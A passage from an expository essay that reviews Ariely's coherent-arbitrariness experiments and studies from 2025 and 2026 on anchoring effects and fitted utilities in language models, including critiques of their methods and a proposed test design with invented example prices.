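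Students might have taken the first question as a hint about the quality of the reading, so the third experiment, at MIT, made the role of chance obvious. Ariely first read a one-minute sample. Students whose social security numbers ended in an odd digit said whether they would attend if they were paid that number of dollars. Students with an even digit said whether they would pay that number of dollars to attend. Both questions appeared on the same sheet, so everyone could see that the digit determined which one they answered. On the back, all students went through the same 21 prices, from receiving 10 dollars to paying 10.

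| Experiment | First question | Students | Said yes to it | Would attend for free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pay 2 dollars? | 75 | 3% | 35% |
| First | Attend for 2 dollars? | 71 | 59% | 8% |
| Third | Pay the amount of the digit? | 35 | 20% | 49% |
| Third | Attend for the amount of the digit? | 46 | 63% | 9% |

More students were willing to attend for free when they had first considered paying. The difference was 26 percentage points in the first experiment and 40 in the third, where the confidence interval runs from about 21 to 58 points despite the small number of students. But both groups in the third experiment still wanted to be paid on average. Students who had considered paying wanted 1.13 dollars to attend, and those who had considered receiving money wanted 4.46 dollars. The first question therefore changed whether many students would attend without being paid, but it did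 not make the typical student willing to pay.

The second experiment, with 164 MIT students, tested how prices changed with length. The students first answered a question about either paying or receiving 10 dollars for ten minutes of poetry, then named amounts for readings of one, three and six minutes. On average, students asked about paying offered money, while those asked about being paid wanted money. Both groups named larger amounts for longer readings. The pattern was similar when the students then priced taking part in a study of decision-making, with the two questions swapped between the groups.

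Here the order of the options reverses, which goes beyond the shifts in level described so far. The dollar amounts are orderly in both groups, but people who pay more for six minutes than for one prefer the longer reading, while people who demand more for six minutes prefer the shorter one. No increasing function *g*ₐ can turn one of these orders into the other.

Some of that reversal may come from the wording. The group first asked about being paid had to state the least they would accept for each length, which made it hard to say they would gladly pay. The third experiment is stronger here because everyone answered the same questions about both paying and being paid.

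An arbitrary sign is harder to explain with the scale account than an arbitrary size. Someone who dislikes poetry readings might ask for 2 dollars or for 6 to attend one, depending on how large a dollar seems to her. But stretching or compressing the dollar scale gives her no reason to offer money. If *g*ₐ is increasing and *g*ₐ(0) = 0, the price always has the same sign as the underlying value. A student deciding whether to attend for free compares the reading with whatever else she could do in those 15 minutes. No money changes hands, so how large a dollar seems should not affect her decision.

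A defender of the scale account could reply that "free" is also a price. It may look like a bargain to someone who has just considered paying, and like a bad deal to someone who has just considered being paid. The whole scale, including its zero, would then shift, and students within a few dollars of indifference would change their decision. The $3.33 gap between average values in the third experiment fits this account. But such a shift changes whether a student will listen to poems for 15 minutes without pay, which is more than a change in how she uses dollars.

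The digit results fit this reply poorly. If considering a number shifts the scale, a student who considered paying 8 dollars should give different answers from one who considered paying 2. Once Ariely and colleagues accounted for whether the digit was odd or even, its size had no apparent effect on the students' prices or on their willingness to attend for free. The direction of the question did matter, but 81 students are too few to rule out a modest effect of the amount.

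Bargaining could explain part of the difference. The price list was supposedly meant to help Ariely find out whether he would need to pay people to attend, which gave students a reason to hold out for money. Both groups saw the same list and both opening questions, but those who had just answered the question about payment may have been more inclined to hold out.

Ariely and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous experience and accept that other experiences are clearly good or bad. A professor's poetry reading includes things a student might enjoy and things she might not, and the direction of the first question may affect which she thinks about. That would change how she values the reading, as Chapman and Johnson's explanation allows. A scream through headphones has fewer attractions to think of, so the poetry results do not show that the anchors in the sound experiments worked the same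 way.

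## Irrelevant numbers in prompts to language models

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether irrelevant numbers in a prompt change language models' answers. They often do, but the size of the effect varies widely between models. Most of the questions were about facts rather than prices.

### A dice total before a sentencing question

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev 1.13.0, a model that reads a written question and, instead of writing text, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Between September 30 and October 5, 2026, the researchers gave it the same shoplifting case 5,500 times. Each prompt began with the total of two tossed dice, from 2 to 12, and Jev then rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. The researchers averaged the possible sentences, weighted by Jev's probabilities, so an even split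 between 6 and 7 months would count as 6.5.

The mean sentence was 6.248 months after a total of 3 and 6.550 months after a total of 9. The difference of 0.302 months, about nine days, has a confidence interval from 0.287 to 0.318. In the human experiment that inspired the test, participants tossed the dice themselves and gave 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 after a 9, a difference more than eight times as large. Jev's interval is narrow because the researchers asked about one case thousands of times, so it doesn't measure how much the dice would matter in another case.

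Jev's mean sentence fell as the dice total rose from 2 to 4, then generally rose from 5 onwards. If the total simply pulled the answer towards itself, the mean sentence should have been shortest after a 2, but it was longer after a 2 (6.338 months) than after a 3.

Jev also returns a confidence score, which is close to zero when its probabilities are spread almost evenly over the options. The average score was never above 17.6 percent, and it was 0.8 percent after a dice total of 12. An even spread over the whole scale would give a mean of 6 months, not far from Jev's means. Jev's probabilities hardly favored any sentence, so a small change in them could move the mean sentence. Every prompt contained a dice total, so the experiment cannot show what Jev would have answered without one.

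### The log anchoring index

The effect of a random number on a model's answer is easier to interpret when it can be compared with the effect of the same number presented as credible information. Jhang (2026) made this comparison in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using 50 factual questions about quantities in October and November 2026. The models were gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last at a low and a high setting. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed it to a "reliable reference source". The models received every question in a fresh context.

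Jhang measured the effect with a log anchoring index, adapted from an older index for people:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose the true answer is 120, so the anchors are 180 and 80, and a model estimates 132 after the high anchor and 110 after the low one. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.2, whose natural logarithm is 0.182. The anchors differ by a factor of 2.25, whose natural logarithm is 0.811. The index is 0.182 ÷ 0.811, or about 0.22. It would be 0 if the anchors made no difference, and 1 if the estimates differed by the same factor as the anchors, as they would if the model repeated each anchor as its estimate.

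Because the index uses ratios, it can combine questions about kilograms with questions about years. If an anchor multiplies every valuation by the same factor, the index is the same for every item, but if it adds the same amount to each, the index is higher for cheap items than for expensive ones.

With random numbers, the average index for Qwen3-8B was about 0.946. Its estimates after high anchors were therefore typically 2.15 times as large as those after low anchors. Jhang also asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them, which lowered the index to 0.338. The same change raised the index for gpt-oss-120b from 0.039 to 0.197, so asking for several estimates does not help every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol had small indices for random numbers.

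A small index on a factual question may only mean that the model knows the answer. In a preliminary round, gpt-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the true answers that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. Ignoring the "reliable" source is also not a mistake, since its number is always wrong by a factor of 1.5. The newer models' low scores are good evidence that a random number rarely displaces a fact they have learned, but they provide little evidence about questions with no fact to recall.

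### Reasoning and confidence

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, compared two ways of presenting an anchor to 11 models. In 60 questions, the model first said whether the quantity was higher or lower than the anchor, as people did in the wheel of fortune experiment. In 40 others, the prompt mentioned a number on a slot machine before asking, for instance, how much a pelican weighs. Huang and colleagues repeated each question up to 100 times per condition and counted it as anchored if the answers changed significantly and by more than a set amount.

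| Model | Anchored after a higher-or-lower question | Anchored after a slot machine number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% |

In all but the smallest of these models, the slot machine affected the answers to fewer questions than the higher-or-lower comparison did. A model could take the comparison as a hint, because people who ask whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords usually have some reason for choosing that number. The slot machine figures have a different weakness, because they include answers that moved away from the number as well as towards it.

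Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering offers some protection. For irrelevant numbers, the evidence is a difference of a few questions between models. Qwen3-235B changed its answers on two of 40 questions, DeepSeek-R1 on six of 40, and GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, on five of 39. Takenami and colleagues' *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) included the reasoning models o1 and QwQ in simulated price negotiations, and according to Jhang's summary, these two were less anchored than other models. But a seller's opening offer contains information about what the seller might accept, so following it can be sensible.

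Older models stayed anchored even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the number. Jhang cites work by Lou and Sun that found this in stronger GPT models. In an early version of that work, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 and GPT-4o usually gave nearly the same answer all 30 times they were asked a question, but their answers varied widely on the eight questions with an irrelevant hint. An irrelevant number can make a model's answers less stable without pulling them all in one direction, and averages alone would not show this.

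A model's confidence in its answer may matter more to anchoring than whether the answer is right. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, describe an earlier study by two of them in which models resisted anchors when they were confident but wrong, and followed anchors when they were accurate but unsure. Jev's shifting sentences, which had very low confidence, fit this finding. So does the range account of human prices, in which an anchor can affect a person's choice only among answers the person has not already ruled out.

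### How the number reaches the answer

Researchers can examine the inner workings of a language model in ways that they cannot examine a student's. One method, attribution, estimates how much each part of a prompt contributes to the answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) applied it to six small models, already old at the time: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2. The questions resembled the one about African countries in the United Nations, with anchors such as 10 and 65. In the main comparison, the median shift between low and high anchors was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 for Tversky and Kahneman's participants.

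Valencia-Clavijo split each prompt into four fields: the scene, the comparison question, the estimation question and the anchor. Each of the first three can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, he measured how much adding the anchor changed the log probability of a given answer. The average of the eight changes is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power.

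In GPT-Neo-125M, high anchors usually raised the estimates, but the anchor's average Banzhaf value went down. Both can happen because Valencia-Clavijo gave equal weight to all 101 answers from 0 to 100 percent when averaging the values. That average measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, while anchoring depends on whether it makes high percentages more likely relative to low ones.

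Owusu and colleagues studied anchoring inside four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each), treating each model as a network of connected components. The models answered 100 factual questions by choosing among nine numbers, which included the correct answer and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine, containing an anchor number, preceded each question. In a matched control prompt, a string of Xs replaced the number. The researchers measured how strongly the model favored the correct option over the anchor option, then ranked the connections by how much they contributed to the change in that preference between the two prompts.

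To check a ranking of connections, the researchers ran the control prompt, kept its internal values on the top-ranked connections, and replaced the rest with values from the anchored prompt. If the model then behaved as though the prompt had no anchor, those few connections must have accounted for most of the anchor's effect.

The top 5 percent of connections for low anchors and for high anchors overlapped by about two thirds. Connections chosen for one direction worked almost as well for the other, so low and high anchors seem to act through much of the same mechanism. Attribution was strongest in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models, whereas Huang and colleagues had placed the effect in early layers.

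Training a model to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most for anchoring. For low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections chosen in the original Qwen2.5-7B recovered 92 percent of the gap in that model. The top 5 percent chosen in the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29 percent when tested in the original. Connections identified in one version of a model may therefore not explain anchoring well in another.

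These methods trace how a number influences an answer, but they do not show whether the anchor changed something like a preference or only the use of a scale, because either change would require a path from the number to the answer. The measure used by Owusu and colleagues also requires a correct option, which a question about WTP does not have. Results also depend on the number of options. The instruction-tuned Qwen model shifted in the expected direction after both anchors on 66 percent of questions with nine options, but on only 2 percent with two. A weak effect in a forced choice would therefore not show that the same model's numerical answers are unaffected by anchors.

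### Facts and valuations

Alexander and Kling (2026) point out in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that accuracy may be undefined for questions about what something is worth. A model that resists anchoring on factual questions may still be influenced by an anchor when it estimates a price.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, give a reason to distinguish beliefs from preferences. They put classic psychology questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, mostly of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. On ten questions about beliefs, which have right answers, larger and more advanced models were usually more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. On six questions about preferences, the trend reversed. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical irrational human answer to four, while Claude 2 gave it to one.

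Bini and colleagues suspect that more training data and computing power help models find right answers, while training on human feedback makes their stated preferences resemble people's. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the small indices that Jhang found for new models on factual questions are no reason to expect small effects on prices.

### A social security number for a language model

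Wadi and Fredette (2025), in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran a direct version of the classroom experiment on 16 language models. They gave each model an invented social security number ending in 95 or 15, asked whether it would buy a product for that many dollars, and then asked for its willingness to pay (WTP). Control prompts had no anchor. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1), Meta (Llama 2 to Llama 4) and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and all now have successors. The six products were coffee pods, a docking station, paper towels, a paperback, a weighted vest and a pair of women's shorts. They aimed for 100 answers for each combination of model, product and condition.

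The average price was 46.33 dollars without an anchor, 30.64 after an anchor of 15 dollars and 77.95 after an anchor of 95 dollars. The low anchor moved the average halfway from the unanchored price to the anchor, and the high anchor moved it about 65 percent of the way. Prices after the high anchor were 2.5 times those after the low one. In the original class, the students with the highest digits offered 2.2 to 3.5 times as much as those with the lowest.

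Wadi and Fredette conclude that models are more susceptible than people, because the correlation between number and price averaged .697 for the models and .388 for the students. This comparison overstates the models' susceptibility. The models' anchors were always 15 or 95, whereas the students' digits could fall anywhere from 0 to 99, and widely separated anchors produce a higher correlation even if each dollar of anchor has the same effect. If the students' digits were spread evenly and the effect was linear, anchors of 15 and 95 would have raised their correlation to about .50. Repeated answers from one model also tend to vary less than answers from different people, which further raises the models' correlation. The ratio of prices is a better measure, and by that measure the models look much like the original class.

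The paper also reports that newer models are often worse at pricing. It measures error as the distance between a model's WTP and the product's list price. But a buyer who would pay only 30 dollars for a 50-dollar vest has made no error, because WTP is a valuation, not an estimate of the list price. The measure therefore cannot show whether the newer models had become less accurate or just answered as less eager buyers.

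The models may also have reproduced the published result because they were trained on accounts of the experiment, which are common. Valencia-Clavijo left the original United Nations question out of his model ranking for this reason. A new cover story, with a number from a different source, would reduce this risk.

These results show that an irrelevant number can set the level of a model's prices, which is half of coherent arbitrariness. The other half is that the prices keep a sensible order relative to one another. This is hard to test with these products because nobody can say in advance whether a docking station should cost more than a weighted vest, whereas a rare wine should clearly cost more than an average one.

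### Values arranged around an instruction

An older study, *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024), has nearly the opposite strengths. It examined how a model's answers relate to one another after the model receives an arbitrary starting point. It tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models with a psychological questionnaire in which the respondent reads descriptions of 57 people and rates from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to her. Together the ratings measure 19 values, such as caring for others or obeying rules.

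Among people, these values form a rough circle. People who prize independence tend to prize novelty, which is next to it on the circle, and to care less about conformity, which is opposite. With plain instructions, the models' ratings did not reproduce this pattern. Rozen and colleagues then added an instruction to answer as a person who stresses one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", and varied that value over 300 runs. With this instruction, the correlations between the models' ratings came close to the human circle.

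As in the 2003 experiments, an arbitrary starting point shaped an orderly set of judgments. The researchers chose which value to stress, so nothing about the model determined it, yet the model's ratings of the other values were consistent with it. Someone who saw only one run might take this consistent set of values for the model's own, but a run with a different starting value would look equally consistent.

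In the pricing experiments, however, an anchor changed the level of prices but preserved the order of similar goods. In the value study, the order changed from run to run, since a model told to stress obedience ranks obedience higher. Only the correlations between values persisted. Rozen and colleagues subtracted the average rating in each run, which removed the level from their analysis.

The study's instruction was also relevant to the task. A model that answers as a rule-follower is doing what the user asked, whereas nobody told the MIT students to bid near their digits. And since the model answered all 57 items in one context, it could make later ratings consistent with earlier ones. The study is good evidence that these models had learned which human values go together, but weaker evidence about whether they had values before the instruction.

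### Crossing anchors with graded goods

A full test of coherent arbitrariness would combine the anchors of Wadi and Fredette with goods that have a clear order. A researcher could describe three pairs of headphones (basic, better and best) by their features, without prices. Before asking the model to price a pair, the researcher would give it a number from an openly random source and ask whether it would pay that many dollars. The test would use several numbers and a control prompt with none. Each pair would be priced many times, in several wordings and with a fresh context each time. Adding a second set of goods, such as three restaurant meals, would show whether the order also holds across categories, where it was less stable in people.

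The table gives **invented** prices in dollars for four imaginary models, with one answer for each pair of headphones with each anchor. The last column gives the log anchoring index for each pair.

| Invented pattern | Basic, better, best after anchor of 20 | Basic, better, best after anchor of 80 | Index for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent arbitrariness | 22, 33, 55 | 40, 60, 100 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 |
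| Plain noise | 47, 39, 58 | 52, 61, 34 | 0.07, 0.32, −0.39 |
| No anchoring | 30, 45, 75 | 31, 44, 76 | 0.02, −0.02, 0.01 |
| Copying the anchor | 20, 20, 20 | 80, 80, 80 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the first row, the anchor changes the level of the prices but preserves their order and ratios. In the noise row, neither the anchor nor the quality of the headphones consistently affects the price, so all six averages would be about equal with enough repetitions. In the row without anchoring, the prices are orderly and their level is stable. The model that copies the anchor gives prices that depend on the anchor but not on the quality of the headphones, so the average price alone cannot establish coherent arbitrariness. A real model may fall between these patterns, for instance by keeping the order but not the ratios.

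The researcher should then repeat the test with all three pairs in one conversation, showing the anchor only before the first. This is closer to what the imprinting hypothesis describes in people, but the model can produce orderly prices much more easily because its earlier answers are in the text it is processing. If it prices the basic pair at 40 dollars, it only needs to have learned that better headphones cost more to choose a number above 40 for the better pair. It could be just as orderly after a first answer of 22 dollars by choosing a number above 22.

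Even the noisy model in the table could look orderly under these conditions. Its first price would be random, but its later prices would be consistent with the first, so each conversation would produce an orderly set of prices at a different level. Anyone who saw only complete conversations could mistake this for a stable ranking in which only the overall price level changes. In fresh contexts, however, the same model would not reliably price the best pair above the basic one.

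A researcher can check for this by editing the conversation. Before asking about the better pair, she replaces the model's price of 40 with 22. If the next price drops accordingly, that price is based on the earlier answer in the text. She can also delete the stated price and leave the anchor and the yes-or-no answer, or delete the anchor and leave the price. Yoon and Fong needed separate groups of people to find out whether an anchor lasts without a stated price, but with a model she can test each version by editing the same conversation.

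Order in fresh contexts is stronger evidence of stable valuations, but a model could produce it without having them. For example, a model that combined the number in the prompt with a typical shop price from its training data would produce the first row of the table. Using made-up products with no market price would make that explanation less likely, provided their descriptions still made clear which was best.

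Finally, researchers could show the model the anchor and then have it choose between the headphones and various sums of cash. Someone who prices the better pair at 60 dollars should take it over 50 dollars, and someone who prices it at 33 should take the cash. If the anchor moved the model's prices but not these choices, that would fit the scale account. Researchers have already used large numbers of forced choices to fit utilities to models, though not to test whether an irrelevant number shifts those utilities.

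## Preferences fitted to language models' choices

In the anchoring experiments, models had to answer with a number. Researchers can instead ask a model only to choose between two options, then use many of these choices to estimate a number, called a utility, for each option. These utilities reveal a lot about the structure of a model's preferences, but they have no absolute level that an anchor could move.

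### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they showed a model two of these and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They sampled each answer independently, in a fresh context. The 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from small versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2.

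With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues began with a random selection of pairs, then concentrated on pairs that looked close in utility and on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons. They showed each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, put each prompt to the model ten times.

A model may choose the kayak seven times out of ten, so the fit has to allow for inconsistent answers. The Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For every question it makes a new draw for each outcome, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

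P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) ÷ √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Φ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 percent, 1 becomes about 84 percent and −1 becomes about 16 percent. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best match the choices, and μ is the fitted utility.

In an invented example, the fit gives a kayak a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a parrot a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.8, and the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of 0.36 + 0.64, which is 1. The predicted probability of choosing the kayak over the parrot is therefore Φ(0.8), or 79 percent. The table shows what happens to this prediction when all the fitted numbers change together.

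| Change to all fitted numbers | Kayak: μ and σ | Parrot: μ and σ | Calculation | Kayak wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.8 | Φ(0.8 ÷ 1) | 79% |
| Add 100 to every μ | 101.2 and 0.6 | 100.4 and 0.8 | Φ(0.8 ÷ 1) | 79% |
| Multiply every μ and σ by 10 | 12 and 6 | 4 and 8 | Φ(8 ÷ 10) | 79% |

The three sets of numbers predict the same choices, so no amount of data could show that one is better than the others. Fitted utilities are therefore on an interval scale, like temperatures. We can ask whether the gap between the kayak and the parrot is larger than the gap between two other outcomes. But the ratio of their utilities is meaningless, because the kayak is worth three times as much as the parrot in the first row and only 0.8 percent more in the second.

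Forced choices can therefore show structure, but testing whether an absolute level is arbitrary requires answers on a fixed scale, such as dollars. If an irrelevant number raised the utility of all 500 outcomes by the same amount, the model would make the same choices. If it raised the utility of gifts but not of sums of cash, the model would choose gifts over cash more often, and the fitted utilities would rank the outcomes differently. Mazeika and colleagues did not put irrelevant numbers in front of their questions, so their data can't show whether such numbers would have either effect.

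### Consistency and model size

Mazeika and colleagues first looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, so that no ranking can fit all three choices. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible combinations of winners are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did. Larger models also made more decisive choices, and a utility fitted to some of their choices predicted the others more accurately.

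The plots order models by their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the trend for "larger" models is as much about general capability as about the number of parameters.

The low rate of cycles is also easier to achieve than it sounds. The 500 outcomes include an asteroid devastating the Earth, a fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak, and a model with only a rough sense of good and bad would rank those three consistently. Sets of three outcomes with nearly equal utilities would be a much harder test, but they are a small part of a random sample.

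Other results suggest that the utilities are more than a summary of the models' A-or-B choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Simple linear formulas could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results.

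The most widely discussed result is a set of exchange rates between outcomes that come in quantities, such as numbers of lives in different countries. The researchers fitted a curve of the form *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utilities of these outcomes, then calculated how many units of one thing had the same utility as a given number of another. By this calculation, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility for GPT-4o as one in Japan. Adding 100 to every utility would leave the rate unchanged, so the rate is part of the structure.

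But the rate depends heavily on *a*, which measures how much the model responds to quantity. If two countries have the same *a*, and their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate is *e* to the power *d* ÷ *a*. With *d* at 0.5, the rate is 1.6 to 1 when *a* is 1, and 12 to 1 when *a* is 0.2. A slight preference can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate if the model hardly reacts to the number of lives. People can be insensitive to quantity too, like those who offered about 80 dollars whether the number of birds to be saved was 2,000 or 200,000.

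Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on superficial features of the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, and relabelled the options. They also put the questions after long, unrelated logs of software work. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, and the software logs left the structure of the preferences nearly unchanged. Of these changes, the logs are the closest to the irrelevant influences that Ariely and colleagues studied, but unlike an anchor, they don't suggest a particular answer.

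### Does a single ranking lie behind the choices?

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) object in *Mind the Gap* that binary forced choice mixes a model's genuine preferences with the effects of how the researcher asks. A model that would otherwise decline to compare a kayak with a rise in interest rates still has to answer "A" or "B".

The order of the options is one such effect. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and 3,000 dollars, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the amount was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when it was 1,000 dollars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in close cases. Mazeika and colleagues interpret giving the same letter in both orders as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they average over both orders so that it counts as a 50–50 choice. Averaging made the fitted utilities considerably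 better at predicting other choices, so it is a sensible correction, but it cannot distinguish indifference from a weak preference outweighed by a habit of answering with one letter.

A more basic objection is that a model's inconsistent answers may not be noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared items within four sets of 50, judging which joke was funnier, which US city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit.

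The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If *x* beats *y* at least half the time, and *y* beats *z* at least half the time, then *x* should beat *z* at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more and larger violations than a single ranking with random noise would produce. The violations remained significant when they compared only answers to the same wording in the same order.

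However, the rule holds only if every outcome has the same amount of noise, and Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary. If we add a horse with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 to the kayak and the parrot, the Thurstonian model predicts that the kayak beats the parrot 79 percent of the time, the parrot beats the horse 55 percent of the time, and the kayak beats the horse only 65 percent of the time. These predictions break the rule even though the three outcomes have a clear ranking.

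Unequal noise cannot explain a full cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. In one example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The test doesn't show how many of the violations are full cycles.

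Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. This can produce cycles even if every ranking is consistent. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. A then beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in voting.

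A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human respondents. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the conflicting values of the many people who wrote the training data. But for the populations of US cities, the effective number was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B, and about three for Qwen 2.5 14B and DeepSeek-R1 14B. Cities have only one correct order by population, so at least some of these rankings must be different ways of guessing rather than different values.

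*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a dominated option, one worse than an option already on the menu, routinely changed the odds between the original two options. If each option had a fixed utility, adding one far below the others should barely change those odds. Utilities fitted to pairwise choices may therefore poorly predict what a model chooses from a longer list.

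### Ladders of graded outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers a decent generator to a kayak, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the kayak. They took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They called each set of seven a ladder. Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether the intended order was clear. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

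Each of the seven versions competed against the same 30 alternatives, in 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. For one ladder and one alternative, this gives seven win rates, from *p*₁ for the worst version to *p*₇ for the best. The sequence passes the monotonicity test if it never falls:

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ *p*₃ ≤ *p*₄ ≤ *p*₅ ≤ *p*₆ ≤ *p*₇

For example, win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent pass. If the fifth rate is 48 percent instead of 65, the sequence fails, because the model chose the fifth version slightly less often than the fourth. The 100 ladders and 30 alternatives give 3,000 sequences per model. The table shows the share that passed for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning before the answer. The last two columns show how often a statistical test found a significant trend across the seven versions.

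| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

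Reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models considerably, made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and lowered the score of GLM-4.5. Larger models didn't consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed on 60.0 percent of sequences without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues therefore doubt that coherent values emerge as models grow. But developers often train small models on the output of large ones, as Ajayi and colleagues note, so comparing sizes within a family doesn't isolate the effect of size.

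The test is so strict that chance alone can make a sequence fail. If the rates in the passing sequence above were a model's true probabilities, and its 20 answers were independent draws, at least one dip would appear more than half the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most random variation, and they report that win rates were mostly close to 0 or 1. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, but a score of 41 percent does not mean that the other 59 percent of sequences were badly out of order.

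In another respect, the test is lenient, because a flat sequence passes. If the alternative is saving a child from a terminal illness, a model may reject all seven generators every time. The sequence is then seven zeros, which never falls but doesn't show whether the model prefers better generators. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1 percent of sequences, but only 58.0 percent showed a significant trend, so at least 22 percent passed without one. Reasoning lowered the share of sequences with significant trends in all six models, so part of the improvement in the GPT-5.4 scores may come from flatter sequences rather than better-ordered ones.

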